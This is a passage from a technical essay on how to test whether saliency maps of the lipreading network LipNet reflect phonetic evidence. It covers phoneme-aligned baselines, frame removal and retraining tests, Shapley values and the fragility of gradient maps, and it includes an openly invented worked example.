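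This interpretation has the same weakness as the reading of "lay", but the problem is more serious here. Bright regions are treated as important when the output is right and as a distraction when it is wrong. Pandey and Arif also say that mistakes were more frequent when saliency fell in unexpected places, but they give no counts, and the figure contains only one example. They had plenty of errors with which to test this properly, since the network got about 41% of phonemes wrong on speakers it had not seen. One could mark the expected regions for each sound without looking at the maps, then compare the share of saliency inside them for correct and incorrect outputs.

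*The Importance of Facial Features in Vision-based Sign Language Recognition* (Pham and Avramidis, 2025) comes closest to supporting its interpretation of saliency maps with other evidence. Pham and Avramidis trained two quite different networks to recognise 12 signs of German Sign Language, and made plain gradient maps averaged with SmoothGrad over 50 noisy copies of the input. In videos of the face alone, both networks' maps consistently highlighted the mouth. Separately, they trained networks on different crops of the video. With one of the two architectures, the mouth alone gave 48% accuracy and the eyes alone 21%. Adding the mouth to a view of the body raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, while adding the eyes made no significant difference. The accuracy figures don't depend on the maps, so they support the maps' emphasis on the mouth, but they don't test which frames matter. The published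 maps show only every third frame of a few clips, and Pham and Avramidis did not compare the maps' timing with the movements of the signs.

### A test the phonetic reading could fail

Two audio studies show how to compare saliency with speech sounds on a large scale. Fucci and colleagues used a collection of recordings in which experts had marked the start and end of every phoneme. They took the 2,191 sentences that the recogniser transcribed without error, kept the top 3% of scores in each map, and measured the percentage of each phoneme's duration that contained at least one of these scores. They found that the release of sounds like /p/ and /t/ scored higher than the closure before it, which is often silent. Video should give a different result for /p/, because the closed lips are visible.

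In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of fake speech. They had no hand-marked phonemes, so they used forced alignment, in which a program works out from a recording and its transcript when each sound begins and ends. They then averaged the Grad-CAM scores within each sound across a test set of 680,774 recordings. The scores of all 25 highest-scoring sounds differed significantly between methods of faking speech, but with so many recordings even tiny differences are statistically significant. The method of faking explained at most 13.5% of the variation in any sound's score. Taylor and colleagues also caution that such maps indicate where a model is sensitive, not what linguistic evidence it uses.

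A similar test for LipNet could go as follows:

1. Choose the target, backward rule and frame score before looking at any maps. The difference between two transcripts' log-likelihoods, differentiated with the plain gradient, is a good choice.
2. Align the phonemes of each clip using GRID's audio, which the network never receives, and convert the times to frames of 40 milliseconds.
3. Write down which frames should have high scores. Lip closures are a good start, because GRID has them in "bin", "blue", "by", "place" and "please", as well as in the letters B, M and P.
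4. Compute the share of the word's saliency that falls in those frames,

$$R=\frac{\sum_{t\in E}s_t}{\sum_{t\in W}s_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the score of frame $t$, $E$ the set of expected frames and $W$ all the frames of the word.

5. Average $R$ within each speaker and then across speakers, since clips of the same person are not independent. Assael and colleagues set aside 3,971 clips of four speakers, which is plenty of clips but few speakers. Training the network several times with different speakers left out would help.

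$R$ means little by itself, so it needs to be compared with three baselines. The first measures motion, replacing the saliency scores with how much the pixels change from each frame to the next. The second uses saliency scores from untrained copies of the network. The third uses the wrong labels, obtained either by shifting the expected frames in time or by taking them from another sentence.

In *The Natural Statistics of Audiovisual Speech*, Chandrasekaran, Trubanova and colleagues (2009) found that the area of the mouth opening had an average correlation of 0.45 with the loudness of the voice in 775 GRID sentences. To find out how much of this was due to chance, they paired each sentence's mouth movements with the sound of the same speaker's other sentences, and the correlation was lower for all 20 speakers. This kind of control is especially important here because GRID sentences are so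 similar in structure and timing. They also found that the mouth mostly opens and closes two to seven times a second, or once every 4 to 12 frames. Shifted labels can therefore land on the same phase of the next syllable, so it is better to try many shifts than one.

The phonetic reading fails if the trained network's $R$ is no higher than the $R$ for the motion, the untrained copies or the wrong labels. It fails even if two saliency methods give a similar $R$, because methods can agree when they share a bias towards motion. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) notes that researchers have used agreement between methods as a stand-in for validity, and argues that a more direct comparison with the model is necessary.

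### When the lips move before the sound

Labels from the audio show when a sound is audible, but the mouth may have moved earlier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used X-ray recordings of English speakers to measure the time from when the lips were half closed to when the consonant's sound began. For /p/ at the start of a word, the average was 195 milliseconds, or about five frames of GRID video. Between two vowels, it was 127 milliseconds, or about three frames. They concluded that mouth movements lead the voice by 100 to 300 milliseconds, though they had measured only /p/, /b/, /m/ and /f/.

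Schwartz and Savariaux (2014), in *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech*, objected that this compares two different events. In "apa", the closing of the lips is audible too, because it changes and quietens the first vowel. They therefore compared the visible closing with the audible closing, and the visible opening with the audible opening, for eight syllables from one French speaker. In connected speech, the lips led by 35 milliseconds on average when closing, less than one frame, and not at all when opening. They found leads of 200 to 400 milliseconds only after a pause, when the lips close in silence. In one of their examples, someone waiting to interrupt with "please" may hold the lips shut for the /p/ long before making a sound.

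The objection seems right, but both sets of measurements matter for labelling frames. If the aligner's label for /p/ includes the closure, it should match the video to within about a frame in connected speech. If the label starts at the burst of air, the lips will have started closing three to five frames earlier, and a map that correctly highlights the closure will seem to highlight the previous word.

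In GRID sentences, "please" always comes last, after a digit, so the lips normally close in the middle of connected speech. Because "lay" always starts the sentence, the speaker can move the tongue into place in silence, and frames cut according to the audio may miss some of that movement.

A fixed correction won't work, because how far the mouth leads the sound depends on the sound and the speaker. In the recordings used for *The visual speech head start improves perception*, the mouth started moving 100 milliseconds before the sound of "last", which begins like GRID's "lay", but 100 milliseconds after the sound of "known", which begins like GRID's "now". Schwartz and Savariaux add that speakers can begin rounding their lips 100 to 300 milliseconds before a rounded vowel if the consonants in between leave the lips free. In "three soon", the rounding could be visible during the /s/, so a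 network could recognise the vowel from frames labelled /s/.

For normal speech as a whole, they estimate that the timing ranges from the sound leading by 40 milliseconds to the lips leading by 200. Allowing for this would mean widening every label by five frames before and one after. Since "please" lasts only about ten frames, the expected frames would then cover most of the word and the test could no longer fail.

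It is better to mark the visible events directly. The face landmarks that LipNet's software uses to crop the mouth also give the distance between the lips in every frame, which is enough to find closures and releases without the audio. This method doesn't work for the tongue, so a test based on lip closures would be much more convincing than one based on the /l/ of "lay".

### An invented example

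Suppose someone has predicted, before making the map, that saliency in "please" will be highest at the /p/ and the /z/, in frames 1, 2, 9 and 10. All the numbers below are invented. Each column gives percentages of its own total:

| Frame | Mouth | Saliency, trained | Motion | Saliency, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Lips closed | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| **2** | Lips part | 18 | 22 | 9 |
| 3 | Opening into the vowel | 12 | 18 | 11 |
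| 4 | Vowel | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | Vowel | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | Vowel | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | Vowel | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 8 | Vowel | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| **9** | Closing for /z/ | 14 | 15 | 9 |
| **10** | /z/ | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| **Share in expected frames** | | **60** | **58** | **32** |

The trained network has 60% of its saliency in the four expected frames. An even spread would give 40%, and the untrained network has 32%, so training has moved saliency towards the consonants. But motion alone gives 58%, so the network might be tracking the sounds, or the map might just be brighter when the mouth moves.

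Shifting the labels adds a little information. If the four "expected" labels move one place later, with frame 10 wrapping round to frame 1, the labelled frames contain 58% of the saliency. If they move five places, the figure is 21%. The original position scores highest of the ten, but only two percentage points more than the position one place later, and it would come first by chance one time in ten.

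Frame 1 is the most useful for separating the phonetic account from motion, because the lips are closed and fairly still. Its share of the saliency (16%) is larger than its share of the motion (10%), as the phonetic account predicts. A six-point gap in a single word could easily be noise. If the same gap appeared at the lip closures of hundreds of words from many speakers, but not when the mouth was closed at rest, motion would not adequately explain the saliency.

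## Testing the map by changing the video and retraining the model

A saliency map can match the sounds of a word well and still be wrong about what the model relies on, because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. Removing a frame and measuring how the output changes tests directly whether the model relies on that frame. Researchers use such tests to measure a map's faithfulness, the degree to which its high-scoring parts are the ones the model relies on. The tests are easy to run, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the missing frames and on how many other frames show the same thing.

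### Removing and restoring frames in order

For one word in one clip, a removal test goes like this:

1. Compute the 75 frame scores and rank the frames.
2. Replace the highest-scoring frame with a stand-in, run the clip through the network and record the probability of the word.
3. Replace the next frame as well, and continue until no original frame is left.
4. Start again with the intact clip and remove the frames from the lowest score upwards.
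5. Repeat with many random orders.

If the map is faithful, the word's probability should fall quickly when the top frames go first and slowly when the bottom frames go first, with random orders in between. The usual summary is the area under the curve,

$$A=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{f(k)}{f(0)},$$

where $f(k)$ is the probability after $k$ of the $T$ frames have gone. Suppose a clip has four frames and the probability starts at 0.9. Removing from the top gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, an area of 0.28. Removing from the bottom gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, an area of 0.72. The wide gap between the two areas is what one hopes to see. Each order takes 75 forward passes for a LipNet clip.

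For LipNet, the best thing to track is again the difference between the log-likelihoods of the sentences with "please" and "again", because an edit to the video can move a letter to the next step without changing the transcript. (One should average this difference over $k$ directly instead of dividing by its starting value.)

An insertion test starts with every frame replaced by a stand-in and restores the originals, highest-ranked first. If the stand-ins are the same as before, restoring the top 10 frames produces the same clip as removing the bottom 65, so the test adds no new information. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the common practice of using black for removal and a blurred image for insertion, and subtracts the removal area from the insertion area. Averaged over four photo classifiers, plain gradients scored 0.294, Integrated Gradients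 0.374, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and measures the output, 0.422. The paper's own method scored 0.494, but it trains a second network to do well on this test.

Any test of a single ranking also assumes that the best set of ten frames contains the best set of nine. Møller and colleagues call this monotonicity and concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many models. The assumption could easily fail in lipreading. The most useful single frame of "please" might show the spread lips of the vowel, while the most useful pair might be the closed lips and the release, which together show a movement. No single ranking can produce both selections, so a mediocre curve doesn't always mean that the map is poor.

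Comparing a map with random order can favor the map simply because its top frames are clustered. Removing ten of 75 frames at random mostly leaves gaps of one or two frames, and the frames on either side show nearly the same mouth shape. If the map's ten highest-scoring frames are consecutive, removing them cuts 400 milliseconds of speech at once. The map will probably beat random order even if those are the wrong frames. Shifting the map's scores in time gives a fairer comparison because the removed frames are just as clustered.

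In audio, the bias can go the other way. In *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) masked parts of a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's frequencies over time. Masking random cells lowered accuracy quickly, which they attributed to the scattered gaps acting as noise, so they also masked the recording from start to end. The same control would be useful for video, since some methods score the first frame highest whatever it shows.

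### What replaces a missing frame

A lipreading network has no input that means "this frame is missing", so to remove a frame, one must either cut it out and close the gap or replace it with something else. The network may react to either edit as well as to the lost information.

Martinez, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Lipreading using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, show how strong this reaction can be. They used LRW, a collection of 29-frame clips from BBC programmes in which the network has to identify one of 500 words, and cut up to five random frames out of each test clip. Two networks had the same design, with convolutions followed by bidirectional GRUs, but one had trained only on full-length clips and the other on clips of varying length:

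| Frames cut out | Accuracy, trained on fixed length | Accuracy, trained on varying length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.60% | 82.40% |
| 1 | 80.22% | 80.30% |
| 2 | 71.34% | 78.12% |
| 3 | 59.45% | 75.59% |
| 4 | 45.90% | 72.72% |
| 5 | 32.94% | 68.74% |

Removing five frames lowered accuracy by 52 percentage points for the network trained on fixed-length clips and by 14 for the one trained on clips of varying length. The missing frames contained the same information in both cases, so most of the larger drop must come from the fixed-length network's reliance on 29-frame clips with the word in the middle, not from the loss of the mouth movements in those frames. *Lip-reading with Densely Connected Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2020) repeats the test with later models and also attributes their robustness to varying-length training.

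LipNet should tolerate small edits fairly well. During its training, Assael and colleagues deleted and duplicated frames, each with a probability of 5% per frame, which comes to nearly four deletions and four duplications in a 75-frame clip. Replacing one frame with a copy of the previous one amounts to one deletion and one duplication, so LipNet was trained on such edits, but its training clips hardly ever showed a mouth frozen for ten frames.

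Black frames are much less like LipNet's training video than frozen frames are. One black frame also disturbs the third-layer features at seven time steps, so the test damages evidence from neighbouring frames. A copy of a neighbouring frame looks natural, but it still shows a mouth shape. If that shape is closed lips, the freeze makes the closure longer, and the mouth jumps to a new position when the freeze ends.

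The best replacement for a removed frame depends partly on how the model was trained. *Training Strategies for Improved Lip-reading* (2022) describes models trained on clips in which some frames were replaced with the clip's average frame. For those models, the average frame is the obvious replacement because they were trained to handle it.

Wijayasingha (2026), in *MoCKEFA*, compared stand-ins on action videos by replacing a random group of frames and measuring how much the model's internal features changed. On UCF101, a collection of clips of everyday activities, black frames shifted the distribution of features by 0.086, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, while the various ways of freezing a neighbouring frame shifted it by 0.041 or 0.042. The smaller shift favours freezing, but it doesn't prove that freezing is a good stand-in, since putting the original frame back would cause no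 shift at all. Wijayasingha rejects interpolation because it can restore what the test was meant to remove. For example, a program that draws the frame between closed and open lips will draw half-open lips.

Scores from different stand-ins are not comparable. When Møller and colleagues varied the stand-in on one photo classifier, Integrated Gradients scored 0.138 with noise, 0.191 with black and 0.160 with blur. The three methods they compared ranked in the same order each time, but a lipreading test should still use at least two kinds of stand-in.

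GRID also allows a more natural replacement. One could replace the frames of closed lips in "please" with frames of the same speaker saying "again" in another sentence. Every frame would then show a real mouth in the right lighting, and the result would be directly relevant to why the network chose one word over the other. The joins would still need care, because a sudden jump between mouth positions is itself unusual.

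### When either of two frames is enough

Suppose frames A and B both show the lips closed, and either is enough for the network to output "please". Removing only A or only B doesn't change the output, so someone testing one frame at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. But removing both stops the network from outputting "please".

Shapley values handle this better. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, applied them to video, with frames as the players and the model's score for a class as the payoff. Imagine adding the frames to an empty clip in a random order and noting how much the output changes when frame $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

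$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of $n$ frames and $f(S)$ is the output when only the frames in $S$ are present. With two frames there are just two orders. If A comes first, it gets all the credit and B gets none. If B comes first, it is the other way round. Each frame therefore gets half, and in general the values add up to the difference between the output for the full clip and the output for an empty one.

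The half shares have more than one possible meaning, however. Let the output be 1 if the network recognises the word and 0 if it doesn't:

| What the network needs | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either frame | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Both frames | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

Shapley values don't distinguish a network that can work from either of two frames from one that needs both. Removing the frames one at a time does, so it is worth running both kinds of test.

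The steady vowel of "please" may well be a case of redundancy. Suppose the network takes half its evidence from the closed lips, visible in one frame, and half from the spread lips, visible in five frames, any one of which is enough. The closed-lip frame gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and each vowel frame gets 0.1, yet removing one vowel frame changes nothing. A gradient can split in much the same way. If the network averages the five frames, each gets a fifth of the gradient. The drop in saliency during the vowel in LipNet's map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the vowel matters less, because the same drop could appear in a network for which the vowel as a whole matters as much as the /p/.

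The fix is to remove all the vowel's frames together, or at least to add up their scores before comparing the vowel with the /p/. Price and Damen list scoring similar frames independently as a limitation of their own method.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a LipNet clip, which has $2^{75}$ subsets of frames, or about $4\times10^{22}$. Price and Damen estimated them by sampling, which cut the number of model evaluations for a 49-frame video from $10^{14}$ to 49,000. With LipNet, sampling a hundred random orders would take 7,500 forward passes per clip, which is practical for a few hundred clips.

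### Gradient methods against random order on action videos

Wijayasingha ran removal tests with gradient methods on the 3,783 test clips of UCF101. An algorithm first divided each clip into groups of neighbouring frames, merging frames as long as one of them could stand in for the whole group with little effect on the model's output. The test then removed one group at a time, filled the gap by freezing a neighbour, and tracked the probability of the action:

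| Order of removal | Area, lowest scores first (higher is better) | Area, highest scores first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.690 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.686 | 0.692 |
| Covering parts of the input | 0.693 | 0.681 |
| Shapley values of frames | 0.708 | 0.663 |
| Shapley values of groups | 0.731 | 0.638 |

Removing the groups in random order gave 0.688, so Integrated Gradients was no better than chance. Grad-CAM was very slightly worse, since removing its top groups did less damage than removing its bottom ones. Removing the groups from left to right gave 0.674, which is more damage than starting with the groups that either gradient method ranked highest.

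This is a bad result for gradient-based frame scores, but the test put them at a disadvantage. They score single frames, and Wijayasingha averaged these scores over each group before ranking the groups. If a group contained one decisive frame and several unimportant ones, the average would obscure the decisive frame. Positive and negative scores could also cancel out. At most settings the algorithm left only about four groups per clip, so there was little to rank. The Shapley values of groups were computed by removing and filling the same groups, which is nearly the same operation as the test. Many activities in UCF101 are also probably recognisable from almost any frame, so even a perfect ranking might not separate the curves by much.

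Price and Damen got a more favourable result. They used Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people doing simple things with objects, where the label often depends on the order of events. Their model accepted sequences of different lengths, so they could drop frames without replacing them. Dropping the four lowest-scoring of eight frames raised accuracy by 20% with Shapley values, 8% with Grad-CAM and 7% with Integrated Gradients. Accuracy could rise because, on average, four of the eight frames lowered the score of the correct class. They note that some improvement was expected because the ranking used the correct answer.

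The choice of videos doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments, because Wijayasingha again found Grad-CAM no better than random order on a sample of 1,044 clips from the same collection. The experiments also used different models and grouped frames differently, and either difference could be responsible. Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM might rank frames usefully for lipreading, but this needs to be tested on the model in question.

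### Retraining without the removed parts

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to deal with unnatural inputs. They compute a map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the top-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network learns that the average colour means nothing. If its accuracy is still high, the removed pixels must have contained little information that the remaining ones lacked.

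Their case for retraining rests on a comparison. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A network trained on intact photos classified 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly, while a network retrained on damaged photos got 63.53%. Accuracy with intact photos was 76.68%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the damaged images being unlike those it was trained on.

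Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients and then retraining the model lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and usually less. Two variants that use noisy copies of the input did much better, one by averaging the squared gradients and the other by taking the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients was used to choose which pixels to remove from smaller photographs, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone.

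However, ROAR itself tends to favour smooth maps. The same 2021 paper suggests that Grad-CAM did well partly because its maps are smooth, and smoothing another method's maps made that method perform about as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a whole missing patch. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a lipreading version of ROAR would probably favour smooth frame scores too.

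This test would also take a lot of computation. It would require a map for each of LipNet's 28,775 training clips and a new network for each combination of method and number of removed frames. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination to average out chance differences. A subtler problem is that the pattern of gaps would depend on the word, because the map does. If the frames removed for "please" were usually near the beginning and end of the word, a retrained network could learn to recognise "please" from the gaps.

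The biggest limitation is that retraining answers another question. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, and argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs were informative to the original. Their own demonstration shows how the two can come apart. They generated data with 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

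where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\mathbf a$ is nonzero for only four of them. They removed the other twelve first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining it held up until the four informative features began to go. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

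But the formula suggests that the model had been using those twelve features. They contain $\eta$, so a model can use them to subtract the shared noise from the four informative features. Removing them brings the noise back, but a retrained model can learn to cancel it using the four informative features alone. If so, the test without retraining correctly showed which features the original model relied on, and the test with retraining correctly showed where the information was.

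Something similar could happen in lipreading. The silent frames before the first word contain no information about the sentence, but a network might use them as a reference for how the speaker's mouth looks at rest. Removing them could greatly reduce the trained network's accuracy, while a network retrained without them might still perform well.

### Covering and cropping parts of the face

Zhang and colleagues carried out both kinds of test on lipreading networks, but for regions of the face instead of frames. In the LRW test clips, they covered a 7-by-7-pixel patch at the same position in every frame, measured the accuracy, and moved the patch across the face. The patch was only 0.4% of the 112-by-112 image, but it lowered accuracy by up to 40%, with the largest drop at the lips.

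Zhang and colleagues then tested a network trained with Cutout, a technique that blanks out a random patch of each training video. Covering part of the face never lowered this network's accuracy by more than 2%, though patches on the cheeks and upper face also had an effect. They took this as strong evidence that regions beyond the lips are useful. But part of the difference between the two networks probably arose because only the Cutout network had trained on faces with missing patches. The best Cutout setting removed 56 by 56 pixels, a quarter of the image. It seems unlikely that 49 pixels contained 40% of what the ordinary network needed, since the surrounding lip was still visible.

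The masking map for the ordinary network still supports the claim that the network relies most on the lips, because the patch was equally unusual in every position. The map is much more reliable for showing where the drop occurs than how large it is.

For the GRID sentences, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network with LipNet's architecture on each region:

| Region the network received | Word error rate |
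|---|---|
| Upper face | 14.4% |
| Cheeks | 6.8% |
| Mouth | 4.7% |
| Whole face | 3.1% |

A network that saw only the upper half of the face got more than 85% of the words right, far more than it would by guessing from GRID's grammar. But the test speakers had appeared in training, so the network could have learned their individual habits, and LipNet's language model helped with the spelling. To check for spurious clues on other data, Zhang and colleagues took an upper-face network trained on LRW's English clips, kept its visual layers fixed, and trained the rest on Mandarin clips with 1,000 possible words. Accuracy was 13.58%, compared with 15.84% when the visual layers could adapt. Chance would be about 0.1%, so the upper face does seem to contain real information about speech.

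These results don't show that a network relies on the forehead when it can also see the mouth, because the upper-face network couldn't see the mouth. The whole-face network made fewer errors than the mouth network, which suggests that it used something outside the mouth crop, but the error rates don't show what. Testing whether it used the upper face requires covering that region in its input.

If LipNet were retrained without the frames that show the closed lips of "please" and still recognised the word, the other frames would contain enough information to pick one adverb out of four. The original LipNet might still depend on the closed lips. To find out which frames a particular network relies on, we need to test that network with its weights unchanged.

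### Shapley values for sound and video

Cappellazzo and colleagues estimated Shapley values for their six audio-visual models from 2,000 sampled combinations of inputs. This gives a table of contributions to the tokens' log-probabilities, with a row for each audio or video feature and a column for each token. The audio share is the sum of the absolute values in the audio rows divided by the same sum for the whole table.

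With clean sound, the audio share was 63% to 73% for most models on LRS3. When Cappellazzo and colleagues raised babble noise to ten times the power of the speech, the share was still 39% to 46% for most models, and Auto-AVSR stayed at about 57% throughout. On the related LRS2 collection, Whisper-Flamingo, which adds lip video to OpenAI's Whisper, had an audio share of 88% even in the heaviest noise. They describe this as a persistent audio bias.

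That may be part of the explanation, but absolute values make the result harder to interpret. A stretch of babble that pushes the model towards the wrong word counts as an audio contribution as much as one that helps. Errors in the estimates also add to the sum instead of cancelling, and Cappellazzo and colleagues saw more variation in heavy noise when they used fewer samples. A share of 40% therefore shows that the noisy sound still affects the output, but not that it supplies 40% of the model's useful evidence.

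Their comparison of input and output timing is more relevant to saliency maps. They divided the inputs and tokens of each sentence into early and late portions, and found that early inputs contributed mostly to early tokens and late inputs to late tokens. The pattern held for both sound and video, though heavy noise blurred it. This is decent evidence that these models preserve the order of the video, and that a map for the last word should have most of its weight near the end of the clip.

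The published results for video are too coarse to show the effect of a lip closure, because they divide each sentence into thirds, and a third of a six-second sentence is two seconds long. More importantly, Cappellazzo and colleagues set features inside the model to zero, not pixels. In Llama-AVSR, the video features have already passed through AV-HuBERT's encoder, which mixes information across time, and there are only 12.5 per second. A feature labelled with the time of the /p/ may also contain information about the vowel after it. To measure how much each frame contributes, one would have to replace frames before they enter the encoder, which takes more computation because the encoder must run again for every combination of replaced frames.

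### Whether separate training runs agree

We might expect a good method to give similar maps for networks that learn the same task from the same data. Gaofei Shen and colleagues tested this in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a pre-trained audio model, nine times for each task with different random seeds. The tasks were to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, and the meaning of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine runs gave almost identical answers.

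For each recording, Shen and colleagues took the top-scoring 20% of the input in one run and measured how much of it was also in the top 20% in another run. Unrelated maps would overlap by about 20%. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap was still at most 50% for most tasks. Plain gradients usually did worse. Adding up the scores over frames or whole words barely helped, which suggests that frame scores may not average out the noise in pixel scores.

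Agreement was much better only when whole words were removed from the recording and the task was to understand a command. That task depends on a few particular words, so removing one of them has a large effect on any network that has learned it. Removing whole words gave inconsistent results for identifying speakers or their gender, where the evidence is spread over the entire recording.

Shen and colleagues assume that networks with the same architecture and nearly the same answers use similar evidence, so they attribute the low agreement to the methods. That is plausible, but the networks could also be using different evidence. When any one of several clues in a recording is enough, networks from nine training runs may rely on different clues, and their maps would then disagree even if each were faithful. "Please" is similar, because a network could tell it apart from three other adverbs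 by the closed lips, the spread lips or the movement between them.

Removal tests can help separate these explanations. One could train LipNet nine times, rank the frames of each clip by gradient, and measure the loss from removing each short block of frames. If the same blocks matter in all nine networks but the gradient rankings differ, the gradients are unreliable. If the important blocks differ too, the networks may have learned to read the word differently, and a map from one of them doesn't show which frames LipNet relies on in general.

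## What a saliency map can and cannot establish about how the model reads speech

When Assael and colleagues concluded that LipNet attends to the phonologically important parts of a video, they could have meant several things, some much easier to establish than others. Here are four, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim about the network | Evidence it needs | Why the claim above it is not enough |
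|---|---|---|
| Its output is sensitive to this frame | The plain gradient of a stated target | |
| The word depends on this frame | Replacing the frame, alone and with its neighbours, in the same trained network | A network can be sensitive to a frame that contains no evidence |
| It uses the phonetic event in the frame, such as the closed lips | Changing only the lips, in many clips and speakers | The frame also shows movement, timing and the speaker's face |
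| It identifies words as a phonetician would | The right response to the same event in new words and positions | With few words to choose from, one crude clue may be enough |

A plain gradient establishes sensitivity, more or less by definition. LipNet's maps don't quite establish even that, because they use guided backpropagation, which doesn't compute a derivative. Every claim further down the table needs evidence from outside the map.

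### High gradients where there is no evidence

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images in which one half contained a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other contained a square pattern that was the same for both digits. The digit was at the top in about half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks learned to name the digit with 99.99% accuracy, and setting the square pattern to zero changed almost none of their answers. The networks therefore did not rely on the pattern, yet the plain gradient highlighted both halves.

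The cause seems to be that the digit's position varied. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the gradient highlighted the digit and not the pattern. They use the term feature leakage for cases where the map for one image also highlights the places where other images have their evidence. They also proved a version of this effect for an idealised, extremely wide network with one hidden layer, whose gradient can be equally large in every position where evidence appears in any image and zero everywhere else.

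The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here. A network that must recognise a digit in either half has to react if one starts to appear, so small changes to the square pattern affect the output even though the pattern itself contributes nothing to the answer.

Something similar could happen with GRID. The word "please" starts at different frames in different clips, so LipNet has to respond to closed lips at any of them. A frame near the /p/ might then have a high score only because the lips are closed at that point in other clips. This is a guess by analogy with still images, but easy to check by replacing that frame and seeing whether the output changes.

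Shah and colleagues also tested ordinary pictures by retraining. They kept only the fraction $k$ of pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on what was left, did the same for the pixels with the smallest gradients, and compared the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k).$$

In a good map, the pixels with the largest gradients should be more informative than those with the smallest, which makes the difference positive. It was positive for a small network trained on photographs of house numbers. For a similar network trained on pictures of clothes, ranking pixels by gradient was mostly no better than ranking them at random. For larger networks on two collections of photographs, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more informative.

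Retraining shows where the information is but not what the original network used, so the images with two halves are better evidence. Shah and colleagues differentiated logits, which can contain terms that don't affect the prediction, but they got the same results with the training loss, so the choice of target doesn't explain the results. The maps were much better for networks trained to withstand adversarial changes, tiny alterations chosen to cause mistakes. Training LipNet this way might make its maps easier to trust, but they would describe the newly trained network rather than the original.

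### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

A gradient describes the network at one exact input, and a nearly identical input can have a very different gradient. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random. The predicted classes stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the maps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. (Two unrelated maps of a 224-by-224 image would share about 2%.) Changes designed to disrupt the map altered it far more. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it, although the network still classified the picture as a truck.

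The reason is curvature. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target $S$, a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by about

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta .$$

If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the Hessian $H$ is zero and the saliency map is the same for every input. In a deep network, the gradient changes sharply at many points, and an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the gradient.

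Ghorbani and colleagues point out that each map correctly measures sensitivity at its own input, and that the network, not the map, is fragile. That seems right, but it makes the map less useful. If saving a GRID clip in another video format moved the peak from the /p/ to the vowel, both maps could be correct, but neither would support a general statement about how LipNet recognises "please".

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that two inputs can look alike to a person and still differ considerably for the network. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when random noise reached up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it reached up to 0.06. They propose comparing maps only between inputs that are close together and have nearly the same logit for the predicted class. The rule is sensible but only partly answers Ghorbani and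 colleagues, whose altered images kept their labels and roughly the same confidence.

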